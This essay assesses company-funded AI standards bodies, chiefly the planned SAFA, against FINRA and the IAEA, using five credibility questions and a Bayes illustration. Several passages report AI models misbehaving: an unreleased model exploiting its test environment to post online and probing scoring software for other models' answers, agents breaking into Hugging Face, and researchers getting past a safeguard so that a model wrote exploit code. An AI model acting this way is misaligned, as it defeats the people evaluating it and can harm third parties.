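# The IAEA comparison and company-funded AI evaluation: what makes an oversight body credible

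## What is in dispute, and how to test a comparison between institutions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In 2026 they began planning an organisation to set safety standards for such models, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe as an industry-funded body that oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body may lack such supervision, since The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the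 companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Its provisional name is reportedly the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

An older comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental agency whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People calling for oversight of AI have pointed to it since at least 2023. Like the organisation that brokerage firms pay for, the IAEA inspects things that powerful parties would rather keep private, but it has the backing of states. The question here is whether an AI body's resemblance to either organisation gives outsiders a reason to believe its reports.

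### What an evaluation is, and why outsiders cannot easily check one

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its protections hold. The tester gives the model a task, some tools and a limit on time or attempts, then scores the result. For instance, a tester might check whether a model could help a hacker by placing it in a closed practice network, telling it to reach a protected file, and recording how far it gets.

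Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the only evaluator outside the United States to get access was the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Within a week, the institute published an evaluation warning that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure.

Almost nobody could repeat that test, because almost nobody had the model. Even after a release, outsiders know only what the company reports about the test conditions that affect the score, such as which tools the model had, how many tries it got and whether its safeguards were on. Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model broke into a network would also serve as instructions for doing it. A developer can also tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests the developer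 has seen, so that a good score reflects familiarity with the test rather than safety. For this reason, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an outside body to build tests that developers never see.

Sometimes the model being tested interferes with the test. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts two episodes involving an unreleased model, both of which the public learned about from OpenAI's own blog post. In one, the model spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its closed environment so that it could post a result on a public website. In the other, it looked for a way into the scoring software to see solutions that other models had submitted.

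People with access to the same evidence can still disagree about it. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's account, reported by TechCentral, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. The US commerce secretary put Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same thing, but it had to switch both models off worldwide for about two weeks. Anthropic, a competitor's researchers and a government department had all taken positions on how serious the flaw was, and newspaper readers had no independent way to tell who was right. Other countries hesitate to take the companies' word, and CEPA notes that their governments do not want to depend on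 classified American assessments either.

### Who has compared AI oversight with what

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, is a clear early statement of the IAEA comparison. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. They proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy their models. They suggested that companies could first voluntarily adopt some of the agency's likely requirements, and that individual countries could then implement them.

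Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the idea in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Japan Today (2026), carrying an AFP report, reports that he expected the world might need "something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI between countries, and that he wanted such a body to be able to respond quickly as circumstances change. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), the remark comes at the end of a speech mostly about spreading power, in which he had warned that centralising the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin.

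In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the best analogy for AI at its present stage is with cars, airplanes and drugs, and he took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft, as his model. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release based on mandatory third-party tests. He left open whether a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects should do the testing. He added that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material, perhaps relatively soon, and would then call for harsher measures.

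*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026, calls for a US standards body similar to FINRA, with federal oversight and funding that would likely come mostly from industry.

Two days later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Amodei as favouring a body like the FAA, Hassabis one like FINRA and Altman one like the IAEA. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, but they differed on whether the government alone should have the final say. The comparison is useful but slightly oversimplifies Altman's position. His article in the Financial Times on 1 July had proposed a US-led international forum, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he offered three models for it: global aviation rules, international financial standards and the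 IAEA.

The claim that the world needs an intergovernmental agency for AI is different from the claim that a body funded by AI companies would resemble such an agency. OpenAI's 2023 text makes the first claim, and Altman's speech makes a hedged version of it. None of these texts makes the second. Hassabis compares his company-funded body with FINRA. OpenAI's 2023 suggestion that voluntary action by companies could come first is the closest any of them comes to linking the two claims, but a first step towards an institution need not share any of its powers.

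The second claim is still worth testing, because readers can come to assume it without anyone having argued for it. OpenAI has both invoked the IAEA and helped plan SAFA, and people's respect for nuclear inspectors may extend to any organisation that tests dangerous technology. An intermediate proposal came from company executives at the Group of Seven summit in June 2026, who asked governments to share certain oversight responsibilities with them through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the leaders accept, provided that government and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable. That arrangement would have involved governments, though not necessarily a treaty or an inspectorate.

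### The kinds of oversight body

An oversight body checks the conduct or products of others against a standard and reports what it finds. The proposals for AI differ mostly in where the body would get its mandate, the legal instrument that creates its duties and powers.

Some proposals would have private organizations do the testing and government do the licensing. Fortune (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress that would license Independent Verification Organizations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The stated aims are to stop developers from assessing their own safety and to create a market in which verification becomes a profession. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, to press for outside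 audits of frontier developers and help write auditing standards (Fortune, 2026).

| Kind of body | Source of its mandate | Example outside AI | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental agency | Treaty between states | IAEA | OpenAI's proposal of 2023 |
| National regulator | Statute | FAA | Amodei's proposal |
| Licensed private verifier | Government licence | Auditors of company accounts | The FRONTIER Act's verifiers |
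| Self-regulatory organisation with a public backstop | Rules that bind member firms, under a government agency | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
| Industry body without a public backstop | Agreement among firms | Voluntary industry safety codes | SAFA, as The Information reported it |
| Public testing institute | Government remit, with access by developers' consent | None close | UK AI Security Institute, in the Mythos case |

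A public backstop is a government authority that can review a private body's decisions or act when that body does not. It is the difference between the fourth and fifth rows, and a company could easily leave it out of a press release.

### When a comparison between institutions works

An argument from analogy has this form: institution A has a certain property and achieved a certain result, institution B has the same property, so B will achieve the same result. The argument is good only if the shared property produced the result in A. If something else produced it, and B lacks that, the conclusion doesn't follow, however many other properties the two share.

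Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow and former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has in effect applied this test to international standards bodies. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the Basel committee, which sets rules for banks, look like encouraging precedents for AI. Both agree on standards and then rely on others to apply them. According to TechCentral, Wheeler thinks they worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. If he is right, an AI committee that copied their meetings and documents but had no penalties behind it would lack what made them work.

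Kahn gives another example, drug regulation. Many countries' drug regulators rely on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration, and he suggests that a strict American standard for AI models might likewise become the world's standard. Foreign developers that want American users would have to meet American rules. But he notes that this pressure would not affect a government that builds a powerful model for its own military, because it does not need American customers.

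The same reasoning applies to SAFA and FINRA. The companies' plan may share FINRA's industry funding and the label "self-regulatory organisation", but FINRA works under the SEC. If the SEC's supervision is what keeps FINRA honest (to the extent that it is, which its critics dispute), a SAFA without government oversight would have the same suspect funding without the supervision that makes up for it.

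A difference between AI and nuclear material weakens the IAEA comparison only if it affects why nuclear inspection works. The physical difference between uranium and AI models would matter, for example, if inspection succeeds because inspectors can visit a plant and measure what is in it. SiliconANGLE makes roughly this point, noting that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and enrichment plants, while developers train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility.

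Nobody can rerun the history of FINRA without the SEC, or of the IAEA without its treaties, so any verdict on what produced an institution's results is partly a judgement. Looking at several institutions helps, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. Failures that shared the attractive features of the successes are especially useful.

### Five questions to put to every case

Comparing unlike institutions requires asking the same questions about each. Five questions cover the features most likely to affect whether an oversight body is credible.

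1. Who created it? A body that exists by agreement among firms can lose its powers when those firms change their minds. A treaty or statute is harder to undo.
2. Who pays? An assessed contribution, which members owe under a fixed scale, gives the payer less leverage than a gift or a fee that it can take elsewhere. Money is the usual suspect in capture, the bending of an oversight body towards the interests of those it oversees. Industry money also has a real argument behind it: Hassabis says large-scale testing needs substantial funds to attract top technical staff and pay for computing power.
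3. What can it see? This covers timing as well as depth. A review in the last 30 days before release, which is what Hassabis proposes to start with, could come too late to catch misbehaviour during a company's internal use of a model, such as the episodes that OpenAI disclosed.
4. Who decides? Someone sets the standard, someone judges whether a model has met it, and someone chooses whether to publish. An independent board means little if the developer keeps a veto over publication.
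5. What follows an adverse finding? An adverse finding is a conclusion that the inspected party has failed the standard or that the inspectors cannot confirm its compliance. It might block a release, embarrass a company or vanish into a file. Wheeler's remark on voluntary regimes belongs here: the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

The answers affect one another. For example, company money may do little harm where a statute fixes the amount and a government agency can overrule the body, but it may do a great deal of harm where the company can withdraw.

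### What a clean report is worth

From here on, credibility means the reason outsiders have to believe that an adverse finding would be made, reported and acted on. The definition focuses on adverse findings because outsiders learn nothing about a model from a pass if the body passes every model it tests.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a figure on this. The numbers that follow are invented and serve only to show the mechanism. Suppose that 10% of frontier models are unsafe, and that an oversight body passes 95% of the safe ones. The chance that a model is unsafe given that it has passed is

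$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.10\,q}{0.10\,q+0.90\times 0.95}$$

where *q* is the share of unsafe models that the body passes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, so the risk before any test is 10%. A strict body and a lax body each pass 855 of the 900 safe models. The strict body, with *q* at 20%, also passes 20 unsafe models, so 20 of its 875 clean reports are wrong. A model with a clean report from this body has about a 2.3% risk of being unsafe, more than three quarters lower than before the test. The lax body, with *q* at 80%, passes 80 unsafe models, so 80 of its 935 clean reports are wrong and the risk is about 8.6%, about a seventh lower than before the test. At *q* = 95%, safe and unsafe models pass equally often, so the risk stays at 10% and a clean report gives no information about safety.

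The lax body may pass so many unsafe models because its tests are poor. Or its staff may be as good as the strict body's and spot the same 80 unsafe models, but get permission to report only 20 of them. Both explanations give the same *q* and the same 8.6%, because the formula doesn't depend on why the unsafe models pass. An outsider therefore needs to know about more than technical skill, and the questions about money and decisions bear on the number as directly as the question about access does.

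In practice, the outsider does not know *q*. Someone who thinks a body is equally likely to be the strict one or the lax one should use the average, 50%, which leaves a risk of about 5.5% after a clean report. An honest and competent body that cannot show it is honest therefore loses much of the value of its work. So even a company that expects to pass has a reason to want an evaluator it does not control.

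The formula leaves out the last part of the definition. If the strict body fails a model and publishes the result, but the developer releases the model anyway, outsiders are better informed but no safer.

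## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

SAFA does not exist yet, so nobody can say how many unsafe models it would let through. Apart from Hassabis's essay and OpenAI's confirmation, almost everything known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, whose reporting other outlets repeated. The essay is an unreliable guide to what the companies will build, because it assumes a federal overseer and they are reportedly going ahead without one.

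### Hassabis's proposal, provision by provision

Hassabis said the body could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms. The federal government would oversee either one. The board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community, where developers publish their models for anyone to download and run. He did not say how many seats they would have, so company executives could hold a large majority. He also did not say whether the companies funding the body would owe a fixed share or could stop paying after a report they disliked.

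The body would decide which models count as "Frontier-class" by setting minimum scores on a group of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A company with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab", while startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The framework could also cover foreign and open models. Hassabis wants the body to keep updating the benchmarks, which is sensible because old tests stop distinguishing between good models. But if the threshold rises along with the best models, a system that could help someone attack a power grid this year might fall below it next year, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. A fixed threshold would avoid that problem but would bring in more developers every year, eventually including the startups he wants to exempt.

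Frontier Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This sets no minimum, so a company that shared a model three days before release would arguably have complied. The body would also encourage the labs to publish technical details of their models, tighten their internal security, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety research. After a release, the labs would work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities.

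Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. They would also check practices such as whether a model produces reasoning that a human can read. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Hassabis suggests revising the tests perhaps once a quarter. In the early period, when review is voluntary, companies would be consulted on the tests used to review their own models. The body would later write its own held-out tests, which developers would never see.

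Passing the process would become mandatory later, once it had proved "effective and robust". Developers could then deploy a frontier model in the United States only if it had passed. Hassabis did not say who would judge that the process had proved itself. A private organisation cannot by itself keep a product off the American market, so this requirement needs a law or a government agency. His most ambitious suggestion was that the body could coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs if things became serious enough. That probably needs government too, because competitors risk breaking antitrust law if they agree among themselves to produce less.

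### How the plan lost its federal half

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They discuss the design as a body that would report to the SEC.

Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's report that the draft did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) gives a fuller account of the same report in Chinese and points to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Both explanations can be true, since the two men may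 have influenced officials. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

On this account, the three companies had wanted supervision and the government told them to start alone, so going ahead without the government would not be an attempt to escape supervision. The sources are unnamed, though, and some of them may have had an interest in telling the story that way.

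Events over the summer added pressure. During a security test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-source code. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction and wrote on X that this was why Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). OpenAI's confirmation followed on 15 September. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was also calling on the US government to set formal standards and create a regulator.

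### What SAFA would do, as reported

Most of the functions attributed to SAFA involve writing rules. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set norms for how developers report safety incidents, spell out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice, and accredit independent auditors. The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of that work. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want additional testing beyond what it does, but they have not settled who would do what.

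Calling SAFA a company-funded evaluator may therefore be premature. If it only writes standards and accredits auditors, someone else will do the testing, quite possibly a firm that the developer chooses and pays. Outsiders would then have to trust that firm as well as SAFA.

No appointments to the top posts have been announced, but the names in circulation include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. ETV Bharat reports that the companies are already approaching Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 cautions that nobody had formally contacted some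 of the people on the list, and that some may no longer be under consideration. The list draws on both parties, which could help SAFA outlast a change of government but would not make it independent of the companies. A conflict-of-interest rule would have to address ties such as Christiano's seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

Meta and many open-source developers would reportedly stay outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models crossed the threshold. It is unclear how SAFA could apply its standards to a company that never joined. The group has not settled how membership would work, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. Coverage up to early December 2026 appears to report no launch, chief executive, charter or budget.

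### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is weaker than the order the government had dropped. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). A company that missed its commitments would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty.

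Meta and Nvidia signed, although their chief executives had opposed the draft order. One plausible reason is that the accord requires much less of them. An auditor who reports to a committee of the company's own directors may well leave the directors better informed, but outsiders learn something only if the auditor can publish the findings, or if a government official reads them and can act on them.

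The accord calls for auditors and SAFA would accredit them, so the two could fit together, but no one has announced such a link.

### Amodei asks for duties in law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law for frontier developers. It goes well beyond anything reported about SAFA. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles:

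1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, on a pattern similar to bank supervision.
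4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could stop a developer from training or deploying a model beyond them if its safety measures had not improved to match. Amodei proposed no figures.

Amodei's reason for wanting compulsory rules applies directly to SAFA. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed initiatives such as the White House accord but argued that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also wants federal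 law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm even when they have followed the rules.

Anthropic's voluntary measures fall well short of the rule Amodei recommends. InfoCom reports that the company will try a waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants in law. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice for a company competing with others. But Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company worried about its competitors has good reason to do less than it recommends until the rule binds them too.

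Critics objected to the proposal for different reasons. The blogger thezvi supports mandatory audits but doubts they would be effective, because a developer determined to game a risk report could probably do so. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has instead proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

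### The case for starting without Congress

A private standards body can be set up without legislation, which has been hard to pass. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead in resisting it. The White House has also opposed legislation in Utah, where a Republican bill on frontier AI cleared a state House committee without dissent but failed in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

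The November midterm elections weakened this argument but did not remove it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a single House panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

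The companies also have staff and computing power that the government lacks. Hassabis makes this point about large-scale testing, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that expertise has increasingly moved into private firms. This is a good reason to use the companies' money and borrow their engineers, but it doesn't settle who should hold the votes, because a government could charge the companies a compulsory fee and run the tests itself. Nguyen and colleagues accept that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing, but think it cannot supply its own neutral convener.

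If a private scheme worked, a later Congress could save time by adopting its test methods and auditor rules, but lawmakers could also use it as an excuse to wait. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have an industry safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution, which may not solve the problem.

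### Five problems with the design

Nguyen and colleagues think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but they list five unresolved questions: independence, access and talent, measurement, national security, and legitimacy.

On independence, they compare companies that fund their own evaluators with bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the CFR proposal, only money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", though they do not say who would supply it. Company money would build shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. SAFA, as reported, is nearly the reverse,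 because its founders would shape the specifications, presumably with their own money. They have yet to decide who will carry out the evaluations.

The companies could fix the access problem immediately, without legislation. At present they grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and model access into the same agreement, covering even models that a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw either. They also want scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for a frontier developer.

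Measurement may be the hardest of the five. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a developer may change a system the week after it is certified. Hassabis's quarterly updates would replace stale tests, but they would not address changes to a model after certification. Under the CFR proposal, the body would instead certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and would state plainly that early results are provisional. That is more honest than a seal of approval, but it gives outsiders less information about whether a particular model is safe.

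The national security problem has no close parallel in stockbroking. If a test reveals a new way to break into a power grid, the result is worth stealing, and a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. The proposal has three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A purely private SAFA could manage the first two, but it is hard to see how it could manage the third without the government.

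Finally, they doubt that allied governments would accept an American industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats for allies and public interest groups. Separately, six countries and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call" in November, under which developers would allow some independent testing and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that, of SAFA's three founders, OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Google did not, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

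### The charges of cartel and capture

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts the need for guardrails and says the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has since signed the Paris call, which fits his claim that he does not object to safety commitments themselves.

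Hassabis's text partly replies to this by giving open-source developers a voice on the board, exempting models below the frontier and opening the designation to anyone who can build a good enough model. The exemption protects small companies from the cost of compliance. It does less for a company just below the threshold, which would have to follow rules written by its strongest competitors once it grew. 李 reports this worry within the industry, especially on behalf of open-source developers.

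Regulatory capture is a different complaint, that rules are too soft on the companies that write them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) directs this objection at Amodei and at industry self-regulation in general. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture when it asks for regulation. Asking for binding law neither proves nor refutes the accusation, since a law could restrain Anthropic or entrench it, depending on what the law required and who enforced it.

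The two charges can both be true. A standard could require paperwork that Google produces easily and a newcomer cannot afford, yet not cover the internal uses of AI that worry safety researchers most. Zuckerberg's alternative, in which each company takes responsibility for the safety of its own products, would avoid a cartel, but outsiders would have only the developer's word that those products are safe.

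### The five questions put to SAFA

The empty cells mark points on which even the unnamed sources have offered nothing.

| Question | Proposed or confirmed in public | Reported from unnamed sources | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it? | OpenAI confirmed joint work with Google and Anthropic | The three companies, without government oversight | Legal form, charter and membership |
| Who pays? | Hassabis: mostly industry | | Amounts, and whether a company can stop paying |
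| What can it see? | Hassabis: voluntary review up to 30 days before release | Support for outside testing before release | Whether SAFA tests models itself, and whether it sees internal ones |
| Who decides? | Hassabis: a board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Candidates for chief executive and chair | Number of seats, power to appoint, right to publish |
| What follows an adverse finding? | Hassabis: eventually, no deployment in the United States | | Any penalty at all |

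The companies could fill in most of the last column themselves. A charter could let SAFA's staff publish findings without the developer's consent, and contracts could commit money and model access for years. Members could also agree to hold back a model that failed. But a developer that found the delay too expensive could resign and release the model anyway. Without government backing, SAFA could do little more than tell the public about the release.

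## The IAEA: its legal powers, money and record

The IAEA also depends on others to act on its findings. Its inspectors cannot seize uranium or close a plant. They have a legal right to inspect, which nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted by treaty, and the agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council, whose sanctions bind every country. Inspectors have sometimes missed a secret weapons programme. At other times they found one and governments failed to stop it. Better instruments would help inspectors find secret programmes but would not make governments act.

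### From the Statute to the Additional Protocol

The agency's founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in 1957. It directs the agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody uses the agency's help for weapons. Article XII gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, but only for projects that the agency assists and activities that governments have asked it to check. A country that built its nuclear facilities without the agency's help and did not ask for checks would not have to admit inspectors under the Statute.

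In its early years, the IAEA worked plant by plant. A supplier such as the United States might sell a reactor on condition that the buyer let inspectors monitor it. These agreements covered specified facilities or materials, and any nuclear material the facilities later produced, according to the IAEA's comparison of its agreements. If the buyer then built its own second reactor next door, that one could stay closed to inspectors.

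The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, changed this. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on their civilian nuclear work. In return they got access to peaceful technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to pursue disarmament. The five did not have to accept inspections. Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members objected to this in 1967, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. The United States later volunteered to open civilian plants to inspection under an agreement that took effect in 1980, but it excludes anything of direct military significance. India, Pakistan and Israel never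 joined the treaty, and any member can leave on three months' notice.

Each non-nuclear member signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the agency's model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). The country accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, so it can no longer choose which plants to open to inspectors. In practice, inspectors spent their time on what countries had declared, and their routine visits were to agreed points inside declared plants. They could request a "special inspection" somewhere else, but they needed a reason to suspect that place and the government's consent to enter it.

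After Iraq exposed this weakness in 1991, the agency wrote a model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which its board approved in 1997. A country that adopts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and factories that make centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can visit such places at about a day's notice, or within two hours if they are already at the site. The protocol is voluntary, so the countries that worry inspectors most can decline it. About 140 countries have brought one into force.

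| Instrument | What inspectors can see | What a country can lawfully refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Agency projects, and activities that governments ask the agency to check | All safeguards, by not asking for any |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Records, designs and nuclear material at declared plants, with special inspections elsewhere by agreement | Individual inspectors, and routine visits beyond the agreed points |
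| Additional Protocol | Also mines, related factories and research, any building on a nuclear site, and samples from other locations | The protocol itself, and unrestricted views of commercially sensitive equipment |

Inspectors need early notice of new plants as well as access to them. Under the original rule, known as Code 3.1, a country normally had to supply a new plant's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could spend years building an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA. A modified version requires notice as soon as the government decides to build. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, Iran is now the only country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified rule.

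### Who pays and who decides

Members pay for safeguards through assessed contributions, so a government cannot lawfully pay less because it disliked an inspection report. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, sets each member's share using the principles the UN applies to its own budget. Under the IAEA's Statute, a member whose debts reach two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference decides that the member could not avoid falling behind. A country that quits still owes its share for that year.

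In the mid-2020s the IAEA's regular budget was somewhat over €400 million a year, and a little under two-fifths of it went to safeguards. The United States is responsible for about a quarter of the total, and China for the next largest share. The United States usually pays late in the calendar year because its budget year begins in October, which can leave the agency short of cash even when no country has formally defaulted.

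The scale of assessed contributions limits what a single member can do, but members can still hold down the budget together. Both the Board of Governors and the General Conference need a two-thirds majority to approve the budget, so just over a third of the votes in either body can block an increase. Members held the regular budget to zero real growth from the mid-1980s until 2003, a period that included the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The agency also accepts voluntary contributions, which covered much of the extra cost of verifying the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

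The Board has 35 members. Every year the outgoing Board designates the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced country in each region not represented among the ten. In practice this comes to 13 countries, and the major nuclear powers are always among them. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats divided by region. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Apart from the budget, most questions need only a simple majority.

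The Board appoints the director general for four years, subject to the Conference's approval. The director general and staff may not take instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them. However, the director general works under the Board's authority. Inspectors establish the facts, but the Board, whose members are governments with their own allies and interests, votes on whether a country has broken its agreement.

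### An inspection, step by step

Suppose a country wants to open a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It first sends the agency the plant's design. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings, looking for features such as an extra pipe or door that someone could use to remove material. They also agree with the operator where to take measurements and where to put cameras.

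Once the plant is running, the operator records all nuclear material that comes in or goes out, and the government sends summaries to the agency. The operator shuts the plant down and takes stock about once a year. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count the containers and choose some at random to weigh. They also measure the radiation passing through the walls of these containers, because plutonium and uranium give off distinctive gamma rays and neutrons. For greater precision, they send small samples to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

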